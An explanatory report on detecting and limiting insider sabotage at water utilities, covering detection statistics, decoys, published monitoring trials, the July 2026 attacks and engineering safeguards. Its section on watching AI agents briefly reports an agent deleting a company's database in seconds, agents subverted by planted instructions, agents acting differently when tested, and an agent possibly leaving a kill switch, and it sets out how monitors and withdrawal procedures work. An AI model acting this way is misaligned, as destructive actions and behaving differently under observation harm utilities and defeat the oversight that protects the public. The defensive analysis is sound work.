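The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that the number of innocent people a test flags and the number of guilty people it misses depend on its accuracy, the threshold for a positive result, and how common the condition is. Better accuracy reduces both kinds of error. A stricter threshold flags fewer honest people but misses more saboteurs. If one in 10,000 of a utility's staff were a saboteur, and its system were strict enough to flag only 0.1 per cent of honest staff but still caught half of all saboteurs, about 95 per cent of the people flagged would be innocent.

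A second source of evidence helps much more if it is independent of the first. In every row except the third, the table assumes that each source catches 90 per cent of saboteurs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest people.

| Evidence required before acting | Honest people flagged | Chance of flagging the saboteur | Chance that a flagged person is the saboteur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
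| Two independent sources | 1 | 81% | 45% |
| Two sources, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 50 | 81% | 1.6% |
| Three independent sources | 0.01 | 73% | 99% |

Requiring two sources nearly doubles the chance of missing the saboteur, from 10 to 19 per cent, but cuts false alarms from 100 to one. The third row shows how much these figures depend on the sources being independent. Odd login times and odd badge times are a poor pair, because an engineer called out to a burst main at 3 a.m. will trigger both. A threat overheard by a colleague and an unapproved change to a controller are a much better pair.

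Flags are also more reliable when an investigation starts from the equipment. Suppose an inspector finds malicious code in a controller that only 12 people can change. If one of the 12 planted it, a flag on any of them from the original system would be right about 89 per cent of the time, even though the system hasn't improved. Least privilege therefore makes sabotage easier to investigate as well as harder to commit.

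The same reasoning helps explain why lie detectors may be more useful for investigating a crime than for screening staff. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) says they distinguish lies from truth well above chance, though far from perfectly, when investigators ask about a specific event such as a crime, but it advises the US government not to rely on them to screen staff for spies. A crime usually has a short list of suspects, whereas a screening programme has to start with all staff.

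Buyers of monitoring software often can't tell from the headline score how many false alarms to expect. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested AI models on the records of a fictional company. Two models scored 0.80 on a common measure that combines missed cases with wrong identifications, but one had a false-alarm rate of 2.1 per cent and referred three people for further review, while the other had a rate of 81.3 per cent and referred 41. A utility choosing between such models should ask for the false-alarm rate first.

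*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) tested the remedy in the table. Requiring corroborating evidence cut its software's false alarms from about 80 a day to about 6 on the CERT dataset, a widely used set of test records. The paper treats these records as coming from a real company, but researchers at Google say the dataset's makers generated its ordinary activity at random, which would make honest staff look more predictable than they are. Corroboration plausibly reduces false alarms at real companies too, but the reduction would probably be smaller.

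### Decoys, and how long to wait

A company can also create evidence by setting out *honeypots*, decoys that nobody needs for their job, such as a fake control panel on the network. Opening one is grounds for suspicion, but an honest person may do it by accident. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) models how many contacts a company should wait for before treating someone as malicious.

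Waiting for a second contact with a decoy before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but misses more malicious workers. As a simplified example, suppose an honest worker stumbles on a decoy once every 100 weeks on average, and a malicious one touches a decoy every two weeks. Over four weeks, about 4 per cent of honest workers and 86 per cent of malicious ones will touch a decoy at least once. About 0.08 per cent of honest workers and 59 per cent of malicious ones will do so at least twice. Among 10,000 honest staff, waiting for the second contact cuts false alarms from about 390 to 8.

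The full model uses different rates for first and repeated visits to the same decoy, and finds the number of decoys and the length of monitoring that minimise the total cost. Mehrani and colleagues found that waiting for more evidence can lower this cost. But if sabotage is harmful enough compared with a false accusation, acting on the first contact can lower it further. This may well be true for a water supply, as long as the action is mild, such as checking what the person has recently changed. The model isn't based on field data, so a company would have to estimate the rates from its own staff. Decoys would also have done little to detect the contractor, because her job took her straight to the real controller.

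### Google's trial with 15 volunteers

Most research on detection uses only test data. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of tools that sort security alerts of all kinds, found that only 9 of 87 core studies used real alert data or a live deployment.

Google's insider detection system is one of the few with a published trial inside a working company. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system learns which documents, databases and internal websites people in a given role usually open. The software converts facts about the employee, such as their team and meetings, into one list of numbers, and converts the history of who has used the document into another. Training brings the two lists close for ordinary access, so a large distance between them marks an unusual event. The system needs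 no examples of malicious insiders, which is useful because a company has so few.

In a test of a monitoring system, 15 Google employees played malicious insiders and searched for sensitive information using the access they already had. If analysts could investigate 10 people a day, the system would have found three or four of the 15 and missed the rest. Investigating 10 of Google's more than 100,000 employees at random each day for a month would have had only about a 4 per cent chance of finding even one.

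Google could have found more of them by investigating more people, but false alarms limit how many it can investigate. Kantchelian and colleagues point out that a company logging 10 million events a day and wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of them gets 10,000 false alerts a day, which analysts soon start to ignore.

The trial has weaknesses as evidence. Google tested its own system and can't share the data, so outsiders can't repeat the work. The researchers assumed that an analyst who investigated a malicious insider would recognise the person as malicious. The volunteers were looking for secrets, whereas a saboteur may not need to open any unfamiliar files. Kantchelian and colleagues say the system's main limitation is in detecting harm that looks like a person's everyday work, as the contractor's last software update did.

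### Learning the routine of a research reactor

Williams, Abbott and colleagues (2023) studied a setting more like a power station, a small nuclear reactor that the University of Texas uses for teaching and research. In *A New Approach to Insider Threat Detection & Mitigation for Critical Infrastructure*, they set out to learn how people normally move around the building so that unusual movements would stand out. Most of the team came from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and the US nuclear security administration paid for the work.

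The data came from badge readers, door switches and motion detectors that the building already had. Between October 2019 and September 2023, with a gap of nearly a year, these produced about 135,000 badge records and 7,000 intrusion-sensor records. Two commercial tools analysed the records using *artificial neural networks*, programs that adjust many internal settings until their predictions fit the data, or similar methods. The first tool analysed three periods, one before the Covid-19 lockdowns and two after they began. The second analysed six months of 2023.

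The tools learned when people arrived and how long they took to get from one door to the next. Administrative staff and reactor operators kept regular hours, but professors and students came and went at all times. This limits the method, because a midnight arrival that would be informative about an accountant is nearly meaningless for a doctoral student.

The researchers then staged attempts to misuse access. The tools detected and blocked every simple attempt at unauthorised entry, though Williams and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary badge system does too. When the attempts used borrowed credentials, the share detected ranged from most to none, depending on the tool and the test. The first tool did better on one of these tests in its last period, when it had far more data. Neither tool was good at detecting insiders who were observing the site or testing its alarms. The researchers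 concluded that detecting them would require additional sources of data.

The tools were most reliable where the site needed them least. The improvement over time is encouraging, but the study covers a single building and reports "most" and "all" instead of counts. Williams and colleagues expect a system that keeps learning to raise fewer false alarms as a site's routines change. That is plausible, but the study gives no false-alarm rate, so nobody can repeat the calculation for 10,000 staff with the reactor's figures.

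Their own example shows how false alarms arise. A student who regularly works at the reactor accepts her professor's invitation to watch an experiment in a part of the building she hasn't been to before. She goes back several times over the following weeks, and neither of them tells security. The sensors register a real change in her movements, and the right response is to phone the professor.

A system like this also monitors people rather than equipment. The company could use it to find out who had been near a controller, which would narrow a search, but someone would still have to open the cabinet and inspect the controller.

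### Watching an AI agent

An AI agent is in some ways easier to monitor than a human contractor. The company can log everything the agent does and repeat a test with one detail changed to see whether the agent acts differently. It can't test in the same way whether a pay dispute changed a contractor's behavior.

Many organisations don't use this advantage. *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, a FedScoop opinion piece by Gary Barlet of Illumio, cites a survey figure from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) that 44 per cent of organisations had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing.

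Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ADR*, describe a system that Uber built to monitor AI agents on its employees' laptops. It collects the employee's request, the agent's written reasoning, the tools the agent used and the results. A quick AI check picks out suspicious sessions, a slower one examines them in context, and human analysts review what remains. After just over ten months, the system was running on more than 7,200 computers and processing more than 10,000 sessions a day.

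Of the alerts that reached the analysts, 34 per cent were real problems, 49 per cent were false alarms, and 17 per cent were real but harmless, mostly the work of Uber's own security testers. One real problem in every three alerts is far better than the one in 112 flags in the staff example. The rate was high mainly because the most common problem was an exposed password or other credential, which happens often. Li and colleagues say that most other kinds of attack were exceedingly rare, so the rate for sabotage would probably be far lower. Uber also evaluated its own system, and results from office laptops may not apply to pump controllers.

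Speed was a bigger problem than accuracy. Analysts soon had more alerts about credentials than they could review, and the credential had often left the company before the alert appeared. The software collected its records once an hour, while the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds. At a pumping station, an agent could stop the pumps at 2:05 and the first alert might not come until 3:00.

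Uber added a check that can block a request before it reaches the agent. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were genuine. The check works because passwords and access keys have recognisable patterns. A command to stop a pump is just as recognisable, so a water company could block it in the same way. A command that is harmful only in context, such as draining a tank that is in use, is harder to detect. Li and colleagues found that simple checks fail when the danger depends on what a tool does and why the agent is using it.

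It is also unclear what counts as normal for an agent. Google's system judges people by their coworkers, meetings and managers, and Kantchelian and colleagues say it doesn't apply to AI agents, which have none of these. A water company could instead compare the agents at its stations with each other, which would expose one that an attacker had subverted through a planted instruction. But if all the agents were copies of one faulty model, they might misbehave in the same way, and none would stand out.

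Repeated tests are limited because an agent may behave differently when someone is testing it. An agent's written reasoning can help a reviewer, but it is an imperfect guide to why the agent acted. The safest evidence is the record of what the agent did, checked against sensors it does not control. If the agent's log shows that it raised the pump speed by 5 per cent, the flow meter should show a corresponding increase in flow.

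Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should keep checking an AI model's reliability for as long as they use it, not just when they buy it. They also want organisations to define in advance which behaviour disqualifies a model from access. At the pumping station, for example, a rule might suspend the agent's login if it tries to change its own permissions or logs, until a person has investigated. A false alarm would then take up some staff time and perhaps waste some electricity, as long as people can run the pumps in the meantime. Wrongly suspending a person on the same evidence would do much more harm.

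### The people under observation

Recording an agent also records the people who use it. Uber's logs contain whatever employees typed, which may include things they would not want a manager to read. The company removes passwords and similar secrets where it can, keeps the logs for 13 months and lets only security staff see them. Google limits its system to work accounts and to information already visible inside the company. The researchers at the Texas reactor studied groups of staff instead of named individuals, but note that a working version would need names.

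Monitoring can also damage morale. Mika Aalto, who runs the security training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that "fear-based monitoring" and occasional punitive training had failed to change how people behave. He prefers coaching, which his company sells. *Polygraphs and Security*, a report from the US national laboratories, warned that lie-detector screening would discourage people from working at the labs and waste money on dealing with false identifications. That argument applies only partly to a log of software changes, which is much less intrusive than a polygraph. But heavy-handed surveillance could still create grievances among honest staff, and most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study of 49 incidents had a grievance about work.

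The most serious harm from a false alarm is a mistaken accusation. With 100 honest people flagged for every saboteur, the first response must not harm an innocent person. An engineer could check the software on every controller that the flagged person had recently changed. At two hours each, checking all 101 people would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of one engineer's time. Nobody would need to confront the person, or even tell the engineer who it was. If two independent sources pointed to the same person, the company could justify suspending their access on full pay while it investigated, but it should dismiss them only if it finds evidence of what they did.

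A team from several departments should make these decisions together. CISA published guidance on such teams in January 2026, and the law firm Covington's summary, *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, calls them integral to reducing insider risk. At a water company, for example, the security manager might notice a month of strange night-time logins that the personnel manager can explain by a change of shift.

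Colleagues can notice things that no sensor records, such as a threat made over lunch. CISA calls an organisation's own staff "an invaluable resource" for spotting worrying behaviour. According to DCSA (2026), American contractors that handle classified information, and their cleared employees, must report adverse information that could affect someone's eligibility for access or that points to a possible threat.

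Reports from colleagues produce false alarms too. Some will come from personal dislike or prejudice, and awkward or foreign colleagues may be falsely reported more often than others. Reports are valuable mainly because they are independent of the computer logs, so a report and a log entry that point to the same person are much stronger evidence than two log entries. A report should describe something specific the person said or did, since "he seems odd" gives an investigator nothing to check.

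The bigger obstacle is that coworkers who know something of an insider's plans don't always report it, as the 2005 study found. Workers may reasonably fear that a report will get a colleague fired over a bad joke. They have less reason to keep quiet if they know that an engineer will first respond to a report by checking a controller. At the pumping station, that check could have found the contractor's code while the pumps were still running.

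## Limiting the damage when prevention fails

Suppose nobody finds the contractor's code and it stops the pumps. The town then relies on the storage the company has already built. A tank holding 3,000 cubic metres would last 20 hours at the town's usual 150 cubic metres an hour, or 30 hours if people cut their use by a third. If a crew can start the pumps by hand before the tank empties, most residents won't notice the failure.

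Engineers who plan for insider sabotage assume that a trusted person or system will one day do the worst thing its access allows. They design the plant so that no single act can cause the outcome the owner fears most. This doesn't require anyone to judge who is loyal, and most of the same protections also work against ordinary equipment failures, such as a worn bearing.

### Protection outside the controller

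An *independent safety system* has its own sensors and its own means of shutting equipment down, whatever the main controller commands. At the pumping station, a temperature sensor on each motor could cut the power when the motor overheats. This keeps the controller from running a pump until it breaks.

A safety system limits damage only to the extent that it is independent of the main controller. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes a campaign against American controllers in which attackers disabled shutdown and alarm logic without alerting staff. Shutdown logic that runs on the main controller fails when the controller does. Even separate systems may share a power supply, a sensor or an engineer with the passwords to both, so the company should not hire the same contractor to maintain the controller and the safety system.

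A safety system protects the pump by stopping it, which can leave a hospital without water. This can shorten the outage from the five months it takes to get a new pump to a few hours, but it can't prevent the outage.

*Physical limits* are harder to defeat because software can't change the size of a machine. Suppose the station's disinfectant is harmless at up to three times the normal dose, and its dosing pump can deliver ten times. If engineers fit a smaller pump that can deliver only twice the normal dose, no command can make it deliver a harmful dose. The limit holds only while the hardware and the strength of the chemical stay the same. A well-meaning mechanic could remove the limit by fitting a larger pump when the small one is out of stock, so the maintenance record should explain why the pump is small.

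Some controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to their software when set to "run". *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), by the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recommends using the switch but tells owners to check the software first, because the switch locks in whatever is already there. If the contractor's code were already on a controller, the switch would lock that in too.

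### Separate networks, backups and spares

Separating networks limits how far the damage spreads. If the company runs 12 stations and each accepts commands only from its own control room, one stolen or misused login can stop only one station instead of 12. An undocumented connection can bypass this separation. CISA (2026) warned in July that attackers were reaching controllers through cellular modems that staff, vendors or installers had fitted, and that these modems might not appear in the owner's records or routine scans. The company therefore has to check inside the equipment cabinets as well as review the network diagram.

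Protected backups limit the damage when software is lost or corrupted. At least one copy should be offline, where neither the contractor nor the AI agent can alter it. That copy also has to predate the sabotage. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and the contractor planted her code ten weeks ago, every copy contains the code. Keeping a long-term copy of each approved version solves that problem, unless the approved version already included her code. In that case, an engineer has to go back to an earlier version and review every change since.

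Spare equipment limits the harm when a saboteur destroys a machine that takes months to replace. A spare pump in the same building may burn with the first one, and a spare controller loaded from the same corrupted file will fail in the same way. The company should store the spare elsewhere, restrict who can reach it and run it occasionally, since a pump that has sat idle for years may not start.

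### Manual operation and the July 2026 attacks

On 27 July 2026, staff in Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, found that the pump at their water treatment plant wasn't working. Hackers had attacked more than 30 water systems in the state over two days. The FBI and EPA issued a warning on 30 July, after utilities in other states reported similar incidents. The attackers had reached controllers over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so staff could no longer monitor some equipment or, in some cases, control it. CISA later counted more than 100 targeted systems in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

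Nobody has established that an insider took part. The FBI and EPA did not name the attackers, although two groups linked to Iran later claimed responsibility for the Minnesota attack, according to Mondaq. The events are still a useful test of manual operation, because operators locked out of a controller face the same problem whether an outsider or a contractor changed the password.

Braham's residents kept their water. *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (ASIS International, 2026) reports that the tower usually holds enough for two days, and that staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026) says that workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump. Staff may have used both methods. In Plymouth, a much larger city, staff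 switched two water towers and 14 sewer lift stations to manual mode. Michigan reported attacks on nine systems, all of which continued to operate safely, according to *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (CityNews, 2026).

Manual operation did not prevent all the damage. Utilities told the FBI that they had flooding and loss of pressure. When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, and restarting the pump doesn't remove it. Some utilities had to tell residents to boil their water. Officials in Clayton County, near Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pump station failed in the middle of the night.

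Running equipment by hand also takes a lot of labour. American University's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems and Why Utilities Are So Vulnerable* (2026) describes utilities sending staff into the field to do it. Keeping one person at a station around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time workers. A company with 12 stations would need about 50. Most companies could manage that for a weekend by cancelling leave, but CISA reported that some utilities had to sustain manual operations.

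The FBI and EPA found that the impact of the reported attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual control. But those attacks mostly locked staff out of machines that still worked. A crew can't hand-start a pump that a saboteur has destroyed, so utilities need safety systems and spare parts as well. Manual controls also give a human insider, such as a contractor, another means of sabotage. They are much less useful to an AI agent, unless it can get someone to operate them.

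### Starting from the outcomes a utility cannot accept

An owner can't afford all these protections for every machine. The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed *consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering* (CCE) to help owners decide what to protect most. It assumes that a skilled and determined adversary who targets a network will get in. This suits insider sabotage well, because an insider already has access. The laboratory's *Tier 1 Engagement Expectations* (2021) promises "specific engineering solutions—not just cyber controls". The method started in the energy sector, but Industrial Cyber's *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience* notes that other sectors can adapt it.

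CCE has four phases. An invented utility, which supplies 40,000 people, might go through them as follows.

The first step is *consequence prioritisation*, in which managers and engineers list the events that would hurt the town most, without yet considering how likely each one is. They decide that they could accept a week without billing or four hours without pumps, but not harmful tap water or more than three days without water.

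In the *system-of-systems analysis*, they trace the equipment, software, people and suppliers behind each unacceptable event. They find that both main pumps take commands from one controller, that a replacement pump takes five months to arrive, and that one contractor both maintains the controller and keeps its backups.

In *consequence-based targeting*, the team looks at the plant as an adversary would and asks what access and knowledge each event would require. One person with the contractor's access could cause the loss of both pumps, and so could an AI agent with the same access. This gives the team a reason to spend money on the pumps before it spends any on the billing system.

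In the last phase, *mitigations and protections*, the team first looks for a change that would make the event impossible or much smaller, then adds tripwires to detect when someone has begun to cause it.

| Unacceptable event | Engineering change | Tripwire | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No water for more than three days | Independent cut-outs on both motors; a spare pump at another site | Alarm when anyone disables a cut-out | The pumps stop for some hours and a crew restarts them |
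| Harmful overdose of disinfectant | A dosing pump too small to deliver one | Separate instrument that measures the dose | The dose is too low, and residents have to boil their water |

The last column shows what the utility has agreed to accept. Sabotage is still possible, and a boil-water notice is a serious problem for a hospital, but the worst events now require several separate acts. If different people control the cut-outs, the spare pump and the main controller, one malicious insider can no longer cause the first event alone.

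The method has drawbacks. Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1* (2023) calls it "a considerable undertaking", and the laboratory conducts its most intensive engagements with organisations it considers highly critical to national security. A small utility is more likely to spend an afternoon on a simplified version, which could still reveal, for example, that one contractor holds all the backups. The people who know the plant best also have to take part, and one of them may be a malicious insider. The analysis describes the utility's worst weaknesses, so the owner should restrict access to it as tightly as access to the controller passwords.

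### Withdrawing an AI agent while the pumps run

CISA and its partners apply similar reasoning to AI in their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025). They tell owners to build failsafe mechanisms that let an AI system "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Because adding AI to a plant creates new ways for the plant to fail, they want owners to include those failures in their safety and incident procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. They also recommend thresholds at which control returns to a system without AI.

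At the pumping station, the AI agent might adjust pump speed to save electricity while the tank stays between three and five metres deep. If a level gauge that the agent can't alter shows a depth outside that range, the company withdraws the agent in this order:

1. A device outside the agent's control blocks its commands to the pumps.
2. The controller switches to a simple fixed rule, starting the pumps at three metres and stopping them at five.
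3. Staff confirm the water level and flow with separate instruments, and take manual control if the rule isn't working.
4. They cancel the agent's login, its open work orders and any other agents it has started.
5. An engineer compares the controller's software and settings with a known good state before anyone considers bringing the agent back.

The fixed rule matters because freezing the agent's last command can itself cause a failure. If that command leaves the water rising by 10 centimetres an hour with 1.5 metres of space left, the tank overflows after 15 hours, even though the agent has done nothing since its withdrawal.

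If the company suspects the agent of sabotage, it should have a crew at the pumps before it blocks the agent, because the agent may have left behind a kill switch like Davis Lu's. The block also has to work without the agent's cooperation.

The failsafe depends on people who can still run the station by hand. To keep them in practice, the company could switch the agent off for one day a month and leave the station to the crew and the fixed rule. If the agent saves $60,000 of electricity a year, those 12 days would cost about $2,000 in lost savings. The company would also find out, before any attack, whether the station still works without the agent.

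### When someone suspects a hidden device

When an engineer finds a part that isn't on the drawings, or a few lines of code that nobody can explain, the company should treat the discovery as dangerous and act in a set order until somebody knows what it is, even though it may turn out to be a technician's shortcut.

Protecting people comes before saving evidence or equipment. If a suspect object could be explosive or otherwise hazardous, nobody should touch or move it. Staff should leave the area and let the emergency services decide when it is safe to return. If the suspect item is code, staff should first make the process safe, usually by moving the station to manual control or a backup supply.

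Staff who find a physical device should call the emergency services at once. For suspicious code, the FBI and EPA ask American utilities to contact the local FBI field office and file a report, with details such as model and serial numbers. This matters because other utilities may have the same contractor or equipment. The agencies also warn that similar network set-ups provided by third parties can help attackers repeat a success at several customers. Inside the company, only people who need to know should hear about the discovery, and the person who normally investigates the controller should not lead the investigation if they could have planted the code.

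*Preserving evidence.* Photographs, access logs and a copy of the controller's software may show who made the change and when. Staff rushing to restore service may reload the controller, which can erase the code that investigators need. If the water tank is full, staff have time to collect the evidence first, but if the town is about to run out of water, the company should restore the supply even if some evidence is lost.

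*Checking other equipment.* Finding one altered device is a reason to inspect everything else that the same person, supplier or AI agent could have altered. During the July attacks, at least one organisation found modified controller files after noticing discrepancies across several sites. The FBI and EPA advise checking connected equipment, such as modems and workstations, and reinstalling the software on any device that the attackers seem to have reached. Any malicious code left behind can undo the repair, as it did at the company in the 2005 study that restored its files and lost them again two days later.

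*Restore from a trusted state.* The company checks the backup for malicious logic, then loads software that it has good reason to believe is clean. It changes the passwords, returns the key switch to "run" and compares the pumps' behaviour with independent readings for some weeks. Simonovich, in POWER, recommends routinely recording known-safe conditions for this purpose. He says infrastructure companies can take months to discover and recover from cyber incidents, so having to work out what "normal" looked like after an attack will add to the delay.

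### What resilience costs

These protections have drawbacks even if no saboteur ever appears. A spare pump costs money and may sit unused in a warehouse for 20 years. Independent cut-outs sometimes stop a healthy motor, and a small dosing pump can't deliver an unusually strong dose when the river is dirty enough to need one. Separate control rooms need more staff than one central room.

Some people give up the efficiency of connected technology. Brandon Huston of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association told McLaughlin that he had kept it out of his wastewater system because securing it would take too much time, money and expertise. That is probably sensible for a small town with a few pumps and someone who lives nearby. A city with dozens of stations would have to hire many more people to do without remote control.

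Public money could pay for some of this. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has called for at least $3 billion in new federal grants for state and local cyber security, partly to replace old water controls and strengthen manual controls and physical safety mechanisms. According to McLaughlin, the United States has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems. Even if the entire $3 billion went to them, each would get less than $20,000 on average, which might pay for modest repairs and training but not for rebuilding a plant.

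Many measures that limit the damage from sabotage also help after storms, breakdowns and honest mistakes, so the case for them is stronger than the risk of sabotage alone would suggest. If a pump breaks down on average once in 50 years and a saboteur would wreck it once in 5,000, about 99 per cent of the failures that call for a spare will be ordinary breakdowns. An owner can therefore justify the spare without estimating how likely an insider attack is. A measure that helps only against sabotage, such as giving the safety system to a second contractor, is harder to justify and makes most sense where the worst outcome would be intolerable.

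Owners should usually begin with the cheap measures: practising manual operation, keeping an offline backup, and finding and disconnecting forgotten modems. These are easy to postpone. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* reports that on 17 November, more than three months after the FBI and EPA warning, the security firm Securin still found 791 controllers of one affected model on the open internet.
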